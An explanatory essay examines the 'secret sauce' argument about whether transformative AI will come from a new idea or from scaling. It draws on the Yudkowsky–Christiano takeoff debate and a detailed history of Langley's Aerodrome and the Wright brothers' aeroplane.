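# The "Secret Sauce" Argument: Do Major Technological Breakthroughs Come from New Ideas or from Scaling Existing Designs?

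## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Proponents of the "secret sauce" argument hold that each great invention came when someone found a missing idea or method, the secret sauce, and not from enlarging an earlier design that fell short. In their view, the technology would not have worked at any size without it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use the argument to predict how abruptly AI might transform the world. If AI follows the same pattern, transformative AI will come when somebody finds the missing idea, perhaps with little warning, and not from enlarging existing systems. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

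*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) summarises a long dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual course. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than one with four times the wingspan of the last plane that failed. Similarly, the Hiroshima bomb was a fundamentally different kind of bomb that scientists had worked on for a long time, not a bigger version of an older one. On this view, the first transformative AI will come after someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, and will not be "GPT-3 with more parameters".

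GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, a computer runs text through the network, compares each prediction with what really came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This procedure, repeated an enormous number of times, is called gradient descent. The amount of calculation needed to train or run a model is called compute, and a network with more parameters needs more of it for every step. GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and much the same design, which makes it a standard case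 of scaling, which means getting more from a known design by making it bigger or giving it more material, money, data or computation.

Alexander summarised a dispute about takeoff, the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even this slow takeoff would be very fast by the standards of economic history. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and Yudkowsky expects one, with no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. The speed matters because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff people can test weaker systems and governments can react, whereas in a fast one any method for keeping AI safe has to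 be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

### Mail coaches, skyscrapers and the Moon

The idea is much older than the dispute about AI. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English translation 1934), the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished two ways in which an economy changes. A small shop may grow into a department store through countless small adaptations, and ordinary economic theory can trace that growth. Building a railway is different, because it brings the economy to a state it could not have reached from the old one "by infinitesimal steps". Schumpeter adds in a footnote that however many mail coaches you add, one after another, "you will never get a railway thereby".

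Schumpeter called such changes discontinuous, meaning that no series of small steps leads from the old way of doing things to the new. He set no limit on how long the change may take, and railways took decades to spread. He also did not require a scientific discovery. His "new combinations" of materials and forces include a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials and a new organisation of an industry, and the new method may be just a different commercial way of handling a product. He credited the economic changes of the preceding fifty years to different uses of existing resources, not to growth in savings or the supply of labour. His account supports the claim that more of the old thing does not yield the new thing, but his mail-coach example is not evidence of how quickly the new thing improves once it exists.

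David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, applied the same thought to AI. He criticized the hope of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, without first understanding in detail how it works. In "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he likened this to expecting "skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". In the abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain. He says programmers lack an account of how people create new explanations. Since humans can do this and apes cannot, he reasons that the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds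 it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

The last step is weak because a small difference in DNA limits how much evolution had to add to an ape, but a programmer does not start with one. Deutsch was also writing eight years before GPT-3, when he could state flatly that the search for AGI had made no progress in six decades.

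In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses an image close to Deutsch's but draws a very different conclusion about timing. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which nobody is going to do in a winged aircraft. Two hundred years ago, he points out, no one could have argued convincingly for or against chemical rockets getting there, because no one knew the relevant chemistry and physics. Brooks concludes that human-level AI will stay out of reach for a long time, and that nobody can tell how long.

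Brooks and Yudkowsky can both be right that a new idea is needed, because a breakthrough can come suddenly without coming soon. Yudkowsky has stressed how slowly ideas can come. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from the history of neural networks. In the twentieth century, nobody knew how to make gradient descent work on a network with several layers of intermediate numbers between input and output. The remedies look simple in retrospect, but such insights "can sometimes take decades of toil to find".

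### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Christiano

The argument took on its present role in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog read by thousands. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. People would invent and improve many technologies over decades or longer, each building on earlier ones (gears, then the steam engine, then the railway), with no single moment when the revolution happened. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

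The two timetables reflected different views of what intelligence is made of. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI*, an entry in a wiki on AI safety, quotes a passage from that period in which Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a way of representing causes and probabilities that lets a program reason from effects back to causes. Hanson argued from the economics of innovation, where the great majority of progress consists of small gains. In a later remark quoted in Issawiki's *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he said that they disagreed about "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that AGI requires. Hanson accepted that if one or two insights were enough to create a very general and far more capable AI, and if nobody saw this coming,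 a small team might build it and stay ahead long enough to matter. But he saw no good reason to believe that those conditions would hold.

The same wiki entry lists "one algorithm", "simple core algorithm" and "lumpy AI progress" as other names for this debate. It also distinguishes a secret sauce from a "missing gear". Both are the last piece needed for AGI, but a secret sauce is a big breakthrough, while a missing gear may be a minor change to an otherwise complete design. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from conflating the two. A small change that greatly increased what AI could do would make progress abrupt, but it would hardly count as a new principle.

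Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with his essay "Takeoff speeds". He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. He then goes through the reasons people give for expecting otherwise. In the section "Finding the secret sauce", he writes that the pattern "doesn't seem common historically", and he sees no reason to expect AGI to follow it more than other technologies have. He regards past applications of AI as the closest comparison and says they have depended relatively little on key insights. He asks proponents of fast takeoff for "canonical examples", so that both sides can argue about particular cases.

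Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, commenting on the essay passage by passage in a live chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the request for examples gets a volley of them, each with a question mark:

- humans and chimpanzees (which he lists twice, calling it "quite an important example" the second time);
- fission weapons;
- AlphaGo, the program from the laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go;
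- the Wright brothers, "focusing on stability and building a wind tunnel";
- AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins;
- transformers, the type of neural network on which GPT-3 rests.

The list is an effective reply to Christiano, who had asked for examples, but its six entries illustrate different things. Yudkowsky credits AlphaFold 2 to "many secret sauces all combined in one place" and to DeepMind's unusual skill at combining them, which is different from a single missing idea. He remarks elsewhere in the same chat that AlphaGo contained only a very small amount of innovation relative to earlier AI, and yet it broke the trend in Go performance. By his own account, then, AlphaGo is evidence that progress can be sudden, but poor evidence that sudden progress needs a new principle. The entry for the Wrights is about their choice of problem and their way of doing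 research. Alexander's contrast with a larger wingspan is a simpler story, and how well it fits the historical record depends on the engineering of the first aeroplanes.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Major inventions needed a new principle, that is, a way of achieving a function that rests on a different effect or method from the designs before it.
2. Without the new principle, scaling the old designs achieved little.
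3. Once inventors had the new principle, performance jumped.
4. AI is like these inventions: existing systems lack a principle that transformative AI requires.
5. So transformative AI may come suddenly, when someone finds that principle.

Nobody in the debate stated the argument in exactly this form, and Yudkowsky might well object to it. He also makes a separate argument for fast takeoff, which is based on AI systems improving their own design and doesn't depend on an analogy with aeroplanes. Separating the steps is useful because different evidence bears on each one.

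If major inventions did need new principles, scaling the old designs got nowhere, and AI is in the same position, it follows only that scaling alone will not produce transformative AI. That would matter to anyone planning to spend heavily on computers, but it has no bearing on how quickly AI would improve. The conclusion that progress will be sudden depends entirely on the claim that performance jumped once the new principle was found. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting such a jump in AI involves a lot of scaling. In the scenario he sketched in 2021, somebody puts together the pieces required for general intelligence, then makes the working system a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors. The missing idea makes a larger system worth building, and it can be built at once because the computers already exist. Forecasters call such a stock of unused resources an overhang.

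Researchers may also have found the important facts about intelligence already, and lack only enough computing power to use them cheaply. Issawiki lists this among the reasons why a secret sauce might not lead to a jump. In that case AI did need a new principle, but researchers already have it, and further progress will follow the growth of hardware. Steve Newman, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, wonders whether the road to AGI will instead be a long, slow grind in which people can't identify any key insights even in hindsight.

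The premise that AI resembles the great inventions is the hardest to test. Forecasting from past cases requires choosing a reference class, the set of cases to compare with the new one, and that choice can determine the forecast. Alexander calls the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". In his mock example, one side says AI will be slow because it is an invention like the computer, which people assembled piecemeal over decades, and the other says it will be fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons include Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wrights and the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano's include the agricultural and industrial revolutions, computers, ships and chess programs. A list of favourable cases shows only that such cases exist. To learn how common they are, someone has to pick the technologies before knowing how they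 turned out and then count the jumps.

### New is not the same as sudden

Whether an advance needed a new idea is a separate question from whether it came suddenly. Advances that needed a new idea have come both suddenly and gradually, and so have advances that didn't. Here, an advance counts as sudden if it is a discontinuity, meaning that a single step brought more progress on some measure than many years of the earlier trend would have.

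| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| New principle | The nuclear bomb, which drew on a source of energy that no earlier bomb had used | Steam power, which went from the first engines to railways over many decades |
| Scaled design | GPT-3, a much larger GPT-2 in which many abilities seemed to appear together | Chess programs, which searched through possible moves on ever faster computers, with steady refinements |

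Both sides accept the example of the nuclear bomb, and Christiano has named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. No slightly worse nuclear bomb existed a few years earlier to serve as a warning. Steam power also rested on a new principle, but it changed the economy so slowly that the industrial revolution does not stand out in the graph of British output that Alexander reproduces. Someone who predicted a sudden transformation only because steam engines worked on a new principle would have been wrong by several generations.

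Yudkowsky himself raises an awkward case, GPT-3. He wrote that one could look at the step from GPT-2 and say that "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click". This was an impression rather than a measurement, and it is open to dispute whether the jump would still appear under a carefully chosen measure. The first nuclear reactor is a clearer example of how scaling can produce a sudden jump. Physicists built it by piling up uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. The last addition was more of the same material, but it completely changed how the pile behaved.

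Yudkowsky uses the pile against Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will come first and will already have a large effect. He accepts that there will be precursors, meaning earlier systems with most of the later one's parts or ideas, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. The Wrights built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. These cases refute the general rule that nearly complete technology brings nearly complete results, but they don't show how often it fails, and Christiano's position is about what usually happens.

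Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well at the time. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a small gain on a test. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes radically. A historian with the right measure would see a constant growth rate, even though the people who lived through that last year would remember it as a shock.

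## The first aeroplane: what Langley enlarged and what the Wright brothers changed

Alexander contrasts the Wrights' plane with an enlarged version of one that had failed. Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, built almost exactly that, except that his smaller machine had worked. It was a model without a pilot that flew in August 1903, and models of about the same size had flown in 1896. With government money and an outstanding engine, Langley built a piloted version with four times the wingspan. He tried to launch it in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, and both times it fell into the Potomac River.

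### A model enlarged

Langley had reason to think that he had solved the problem of power. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911), which his assistant Charles Manly completed after Langley's death, describes his 1891 announcement that one horsepower could carry a little over 200 pounds of flat surface through the air at about 40 miles an hour. Langley had added that real flight would also require taking off, staying level and landing safely. He said these skills belonged to "some unexplored art or science" that he was not yet prepared to enter.

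Building a working model was harder than the figure suggested. Langley's staff built more than 100 models driven by twisted rubber between 1887 and 1891, and according to Monash University none stayed up for longer than six seconds. Electric motors, compressed air and flywheels were all too heavy, but steam eventually worked. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* reports that on 6 May 1896 the steam-driven Aerodrome No. 5 ("aerodrome" was Langley's word for a flying machine) left a catapult on a houseboat, flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds and landed gently on the river. In November another flight covered nearly 4,700 feet. According to the Linda Hall Library's history of the project, Langley now believed that with enough resources he could soon build a machine to carry a pilot.

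Langley received about $50,000 of public money in 1898. He turned to Stephen Balzer, who had built the first automobile made in New York City, for an engine. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* describes how Balzer tried to meet Langley's demands for less weight and more power. Manly then reworked Balzer's design. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, the resulting engine weighed 125 pounds and produced 53 horsepower.

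To see how much power a larger copy of a flying machine needs, suppose a builder multiplies every length by a factor L and keeps the same shape and materials.

- Wing area grows as L², because both the length and the width of the wing grow.
- Weight grows as L³, because every part becomes longer, wider and thicker.
- Each square foot of wing now has to carry L times as much weight. Lift per square foot grows with the square of the speed, so the machine must fly faster by a factor of √L.
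- If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag grows with weight, as L³. Power is drag times speed, so the power needed grows as L³ × √L, which is L to the power 3.5.

A machine of twice the size therefore has four times the wing area and needs about eleven times the power. The Wrights encountered this rule as children. In *The Wright Brothers*, the aeronautical engineer Culick (2003) mentions that they tried and failed to build a larger version of a toy helicopter their father had given them.

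Langley's large machine, Aerodrome A, had a span about 3.54 times that of his model No. 5. The Cradle of Aviation Museum's *Langley Aerodrome #5* gives the model's dimensions, and Monash University and the Linda Hall Library give those of the large machine. The figures between the two sets are the dimensions an exact enlargement would have had.

| | Aerodrome No. 5 (1896) | Exact enlargement of No. 5 | Aerodrome A (1903) |
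|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 13 ft 8 in | 48 ft 5 in | 48 ft 5 in |
| Weight | 30 lb | about 1,330 lb | 750 lb with pilot |
| Power | 1 hp | about 84 hp | 52 hp |

Langley's engine seems to have been powerful enough for his enlarged machine. Its 52 horsepower was well short of what an exact enlargement would have needed, but his machine weighed little more than half as much, and a lighter machine can fly more slowly and with less drag. For 750 pounds, the same reasoning gives a requirement of about 35 horsepower. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that No. 5 needed all of its one horsepower and that the wings kept their proportions.

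When a frame is enlarged exactly, the load that bends a wing spar grows as L⁴ (weight times length), while the spar's resistance to bending grows only as L³, so the stress rises in proportion to L. A bigger machine therefore needs stouter parts than an exact copy would have, but Langley's had to be much lighter than a copy. The gap is even wider in comparison with the quarter-size model that flew in August 1903, which spanned 12 feet and weighed 42 pounds. An exact copy at four times the size would have weighed about 2,700 pounds, more than three times the weight of Aerodrome A with Manly on board. The model's successful flight was therefore poor evidence that the large frame would hold together.

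### Launch, structure or control?

Langley and Manly blamed the launches. In the preface to the memoir, Manly calls the failures "accidents in launching" and says that Langley, given health and strength, would have continued. An army observer, Major M. M. Macomb, reported that in October a post bracing the front wings had caught on the launching car, and that in December the rear post seemed to drag. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* still repeats this explanation, stating that the aeroplane "fouled the launcher" on both occasions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* recounts that in December Manly felt extreme swaying and then a tremendous jerk, and that a photograph shows the machine almost vertical with its rear crushed.

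Later engineers have mostly blamed the structure. A photograph of the October launch shows the front wings twisted with their leading edges down, which steered the machine towards the water. A wing that is too soft twists under air pressure, which changes the pressure and may twist the wing further. A 1955 textbook on the subject proposed that this had wrecked the machine. Three NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 thought such a collapse highly probable. In 2004, Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that the loads exceeded what the structure could bear. They also found that the lower bracing posts would have broken. A broken post might well have caught on the launcher, so the witnesses and the engineers may have described the same event.

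The third candidate is control. *Making the Aerodrome Airworthy*, a history of later attempts to fly the machine, notes that the pilot could not correct a roll. Langley relied on setting the wings in a shallow V, which tends to bring a tilted aircraft back to level. Manly, the pilot, had never flown anything before. But neither flight lasted long enough for any of this to matter, so the failures of 1903 are not direct evidence that Langley lacked the idea the Wrights had.

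In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss rebuilt Aerodrome A with the Smithsonian's support. The Wrights were suing him over their patent, and it would have helped him to show that someone else could have flown first. He made more than 30 changes, including a stronger frame and different controls. With the original engine, which by then gave only about 35 horsepower, the machine made hops of 100 to 150 feet. With an 80-horsepower engine it flew. By the arithmetic of enlargement, a machine of this span can weigh up to about 750 pounds with 35 horsepower and about 1,300 with 80. The rebuilt one weighed 1,170 pounds with its floats, which fits both results. In June 1915 Curtiss's crew replaced the reinforced rear support with a single post like the original, and the rear wings folded up during the take-off run. This failure deserves more weight as evidence than the successful flights, because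 the crew had an interest in showing that the machine could fly.

The evidence for a weak structure is thus much better than the evidence for bad luck at the launcher. Langley's machine most likely broke because stress rises with size, a scaling problem that engineers know how to treat. By the same rough arithmetic, his 52 horsepower could have carried about 970 pounds, which left some 220 pounds for a stronger frame. With that frame, the machine might have flown straight ahead for a while in 1903, but nobody could have reliably turned it. The general layout could fly, since Langley and Manly's memoir reports that a French aviator covered nearly 500 feet in August 1907 on a machine of essentially the same design.

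### From a five-foot kite to the Flyer

According to Culick, most of the knowledge needed for the first aeroplane already existed. In 1799 the Englishman George Cayley had drawn a machine with a fixed wing and a tail, and he explained that lift and propulsion should come from separate parts. This was the radical step away from flapping wings, and Langley and the Wrights both inherited it. Methods of construction came from bridges, boats and kites, and light engines had practically solved the problem of power. The remaining problem was control, and in Culick's judgement only the Wrights saw how large it was. Their rivals were building "essentially large model airplanes", meant to keep themselves level.

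Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. Wilbur had watched birds, and in 1899 he built a kite with a five-foot span. He could twist its wings by pulling cords, so that one side lifted more than the other and the kite rolled. The brothers called this wing warping. A small movable surface controlled pitch by raising or lowering the nose. Tests one August afternoon convinced Wilbur that both methods worked. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal, the first person to make regular glides, had steered by swinging his body, and he died in 1896 when this failed to keep his glider under control.

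The Wright brothers next simply enlarged their design. Their 1900 glider had a span of about 17½ feet and 165 square feet of wing, which by their calculations was enough to carry a man. It lifted far less than they had predicted, and Wilbur got only about two minutes of gliding that year. In 1901 they enlarged the glider again, to a span of 22 feet and 290 square feet of wing, and gave the wing a deeper curve. Lift still fell far short of the prediction.

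The fault lay in a number. Builders at the time estimated lift as

lift = k × area × speed² × C,

where C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, expresses how hard moving air presses on a flat plate. The accepted value of k was 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The correct value is about 0.0033, so every calculation promised half as much lift again as the wing could give. The glider of 1901 weighed 240 pounds with its pilot. In a wind of 18 miles an hour the old value asks for a C of 0.51 to hold it up, and the correct one asks for 0.77, which brings the wing much closer to its limit. With 75 per cent more wing than in 1900, the Wrights were partly compensating for an arithmetical error.

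The larger glider also gave Wilbur enough time in the air to find other problems, and during three weeks that summer he made two discoveries that he could not have made from tables of lift. The first was that when the nose rose, the point where the lift acts moved forwards, not backwards as he had expected. His planned response to a rising nose was therefore wrong, and on the first day it twice brought the glider to a standstill in the air. Once he understood this, he made glides of up to 389 feet. Then, when he tried to turn, he found that the wing with more lift also had more drag, which pulled the nose away from the turn. He wrote to a friend that this "completely upsets our theories" about turning.

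Back in Dayton, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred model wings. The wind tunnel had been invented thirty years earlier, and others, including Langley, had already measured Smeaton's coefficient correctly. But nobody had compiled a set of measurements that could be used to design an aircraft. The measurements proved useful in the 1902 glider, whose extra performance this time came from the shape of its wings. Its span grew from 22 feet to 32, but the wings were so much narrower that their area rose by only about five per cent.

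They also added a fixed vertical tail to stop the nose from swinging the wrong way. It did so, but in some turns it also drove the lower wing further down. Orville proposed making the tail movable, and they connected it to the cords that warped the wings. The pilot could now control roll, pitch and yaw (the swing of the nose to left or right). They made hundreds of glides with this glider, the longest of 622 feet, and its method of control became the core of their 1906 patent.

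The Wright brothers needed propellers for their powered machine but found no usable theory of them. They reasoned that a propeller blade is a wing moving along a spiral, so their wind tunnel tables applied to it. The blades they carved turned about three quarters of the engine's power into useful work, which made a modest engine of about 12 horsepower sufficient. The Flyer, with a span of just over 40 feet, flew four times on 17 December 1903. The first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

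Yudkowsky credits the Wrights with "focusing on stability", but they did nearly the opposite. Their competitors wanted stability, while the Flyer was badly unstable in pitch. Culick estimates that making it stable would have required ballast in the nose equal to nearly 40 per cent of its weight. He also rejects the popular story that the Wrights chose instability to make the machine more responsive. They lacked the theory to know what made an aircraft stable, and their machines "just turned out that way". The pilot, however, had the means and the practice to correct the machine's constant tendency to pitch up or down.

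The Wrights worked on the machine for two more years. In 1904 they tried to stop the pitching by moving the engine back, which made it worse, and afterwards they carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front. By Culick's figures, the front control surface had more than twice as much leverage in 1905 as in 1903. They also separated the rudder control from the wing warping and learned to lower the nose when the machine began to lose speed in a tight turn. By 5 October 1905 they had a practical aeroplane, which Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes that day, circling over a pasture outside Dayton.

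The Wrights also enlarged their design. Its span grew eightfold from the kite to the Flyer, more than twice the factor by which Langley enlarged No. 5. They did this in four steps, and from the first glider onwards, each step had a person on board and ended with a list of things that had gone wrong. Langley could learn a good deal about engines and wings from his models, but not about piloting, because they carried no pilot. He moved to a piloted machine and to full size at the same time.

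### Was the time ripe?

Even so, the Wrights' ideas may not have decided when people would fly. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that insight and experiment were important in determining who invented the aeroplane, but that engines determined the decade in which it was invented. He plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that aeroplanes arrived at about the point where engines matched the flight muscles of birds.

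Kokotajlo is responding to people who argue that AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He imagines a debate in the late 1800s in which a sceptic objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed an immense number of trials to produce them. All of this was true, but aeroplanes came soon anyway. They did not need to soar or flap, and people were able to solve the problem of steering once they had the engines. Kokotajlo suggests that size and training time may be to neural networks what power and weight were to flying machines.

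He argues that more powerful engines make a workable design easier to find, because the inventor needs fewer ideas and they need not be as good. Given engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, an inventor could succeed with something crude, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip. But he does not think that scaling up a bad design makes it work. He says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

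Engine power-to-weight ratios would have predicted the wrong winner in 1903, because Langley's team failed with by far the better engine. Both aircraft weighed roughly 750 pounds with a pilot. Langley's engine produced about 0.42 horsepower per pound of engine weight, while the Wrights' weighed about 180 pounds and produced about 0.07, a sixth as much. Langley's figure leaves out cooling water and other equipment, but even with those included, his engine produced about four times as much power per pound as the Wrights'.

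Kokotajlo makes no such prediction, and the comparison supports him about the decade, because two very different projects both had enough power in the same year. But it also shows that the power needed depends on the design. By the arithmetic above, Langley's design needed about 35 horsepower to carry 750 pounds, while the Wrights carried the same weight on 12. Without their better wings and propellers, which were worth a nearly threefold improvement in engines, the Wrights would have had to wait for a stronger motor.

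They might not have waited long. In the autumn of 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres in a boxy machine with a 50-horsepower engine, four times as powerful as the Wrights'. Louis Blériot was making short flights in 1907. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit, and Curtiss flew about a mile in July. These men were not wholly independent of the Wrights. Reports of the gliders had reached France by 1903, and Culick describes how Ferdinand Ferber, who was in contact with the brothers, roused enthusiasts in Paris. Even so, powerful engines evidently got cruder designs into the air within about three years of the Wrights' first flight. Culick, an admirer of the Wrights, is certain that someone else would have invented a successful aeroplane without them.

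The other aviators took longer to achieve control. Farman flew his circle by skidding round on the rudder with his wings nearly level. When Wilbur demonstrated the Wrights' machine in France in August 1908, banking into tight turns, French aviators saw at once that they were years behind. Engine power explains well why several people left the ground between 1903 and 1908, but not as well why only the Wrights could steer properly for most of that time.

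Kokotajlo's evidence is weak, as he acknowledges. It covers a single invention, his data on early engines are incomplete, his figure for birds comes from one species, and many of his steam-engine weights are for whole locomotives. In his favour, he guessed that power-to-weight was the decisive variable before he collected any data. He leaves open how much "special sauce" transformative AI will need, which he considers the largest source of uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. He would like to see a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical.

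### Did the Wrights have a secret?

Christiano and Yudkowsky both cite the aeroplane in support of their own view. In their conversations of September 2021, Christiano listed aeroplanes with computers, rockets, cars and solar panels as ordinary technologies that AI will resemble. Yudkowsky answered that, from his perspective, he could as easily use the Wright Flyer as an example as the atomic bomb. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that the two disagreed about whether the Wrights had known a "secret", the investor Peter Thiel's term for an important fact that gives an advantage to the few people who know it.

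Christiano granted that the Wright brothers "knew a bit of stuff" and gave an economic explanation for why others didn't. The first Flyer was worth very little, and somebody had to make it much better before it mattered. Few people therefore bothered to look, and a field that few people have searched may still contain easy discoveries. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and find the easy improvements, and the remaining ones take a great deal of effort. He thinks valuable things take a lot of work, which he considers a strong regularity, and that higher returns attract more workers, which he considers a somewhat weaker one. Together these imply that in a large industry such as semiconductors or machine learning, a small team is very unlikely to find an idea that takes little work and has an enormous effect.

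Yudkowsky agreed that doing things often takes a lot of work, but denied that this separates the two positions. Some things take 20 people, or 200, he said, and a core group of researchers often can't usefully grow beyond about 50, so more money does not always buy a more thorough search. He argued that to rule out a cheap, decisive idea in AI, Christiano would also have to show that success needs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already bring large benefits.

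The record of early aviation supports Christiano's view that the first machine had little value. The Wrights' machine flew for less than two minutes in total before the wind wrecked it the same day, and they sold no aeroplane for more than four years. The record gives less support to his account of why so few people were working on flight. Langley, who had no motive to belittle his own subject, wrote that people had thought it a field for "the charlatan" and not for the man of science. Serious people stayed away because they feared ridicule, and some who tried were killed. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the historian Tom Crouch on how much it meant to the Wrights that a man of Langley's reputation believed in human flight. If reputation and danger decide who enters a field, the number of people in it is weak evidence of how valuable their discoveries could be.

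How crowded a field seems also depends on how broadly it is defined. Hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight in 1900, but plenty of people were working on flight, mostly with balloons and airships. Someone who counted all of them would have called the field crowded and would not have expected a surprising advance on a small budget. The same choice arises in AI, where the industry is huge but a particular approach may have only a handful of people working on it.

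Yudkowsky has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether cheap, decisive ideas exist. The Wrights spent roughly $1,000 of their own money up to December 1903, a fiftieth of Langley's grant, and developed a method of control that every later aeroplane has needed in some form. But few other people were working on the problem, so the case cannot test Christiano's claim that such ideas become rare when thousands of well-paid people are looking for them.

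### Where the jump was

The aeroplane only partly supports the premise that major inventions need a new principle. Langley and the Wrights both got lift from air flowing over a curved wing, and the idea of a fixed wing with separate propulsion was a century old. The Wrights added a new way of controlling an aircraft. This comes close to a secret sauce, since no increase in size would have supplied it, but it consisted of several ideas and a good deal of measurement, worked out over about six years. Parts of it also had precursors. For example, John Montgomery, a Californian, experimented with wing warping in the 1890s, though he published nothing and the Wrights did not know of his work.

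Langley failed twice, but stronger spars might have given him a short flight, so his failures are weaker evidence than they seem for the premise that enlarging old designs achieved little. The premise does hold for steering. Enlarging a model that flies by itself does not produce an aircraft that a person can steer, because the model never needed a pilot's controls.

The case gives the least support to the premise that performance jumped. The best flight of 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet. Lilienthal had glided about 820 feet without an engine in the 1890s, and Langley's unmanned models had flown several times as far. The Wrights were the first to make a sustained, controlled flight under power, but the distance they flew that day was unremarkable. In less than two years, their longest flight grew by a factor of about 150, to 24 miles, as they corrected one fault after another in a machine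 that already flew. By 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic nonstop, builders were gaining a great deal from larger airframes and engines because they now had a design worth enlarging.

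## How enlarging a known design produces progress, and where it stops

Aeroplanes are hard to enlarge because their weight grows faster than the area of their wings. The same geometry makes large storage tanks more economical than small ones. If every length doubles, the tank holds eight times as much but its walls have only four times the area, so with walls of the same thickness it needs half as much steel per litre. Each doubling of capacity cuts the steel needed per litre by about 21 per cent. Ships, furnaces and chemical plants cost less per unit of capacity as they get larger for much the same reason.

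Chip makers get more from a known design by shrinking its parts. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and when engineers halve its length and width, four fit where there was one. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. As Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*, smaller transistors are also faster, use less power and make each unit of computation cheaper, so engineers did not have to trade one advantage for another.

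A larger operation can also spread its fixed costs, because a mould costs the same whether the factory uses it for a hundred products or a million. With enough orders, each worker can specialise. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recalls the pin factory that Adam Smith described in 1776. Ten workers made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, though by Smith's account none of them could have made 20 a day working alone.

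### The learning curve

Producers also get better with experience. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of the cost of aeroplanes against the number already built. Wright's law, or the learning curve, takes its name from him and not from Wilbur and Orville. Its usual form is

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b),

where n is cumulative output, the number of units made so far, and b measures how fast the cost falls. This is a power law, the same mathematical form as the scaling laws with which AI researchers predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

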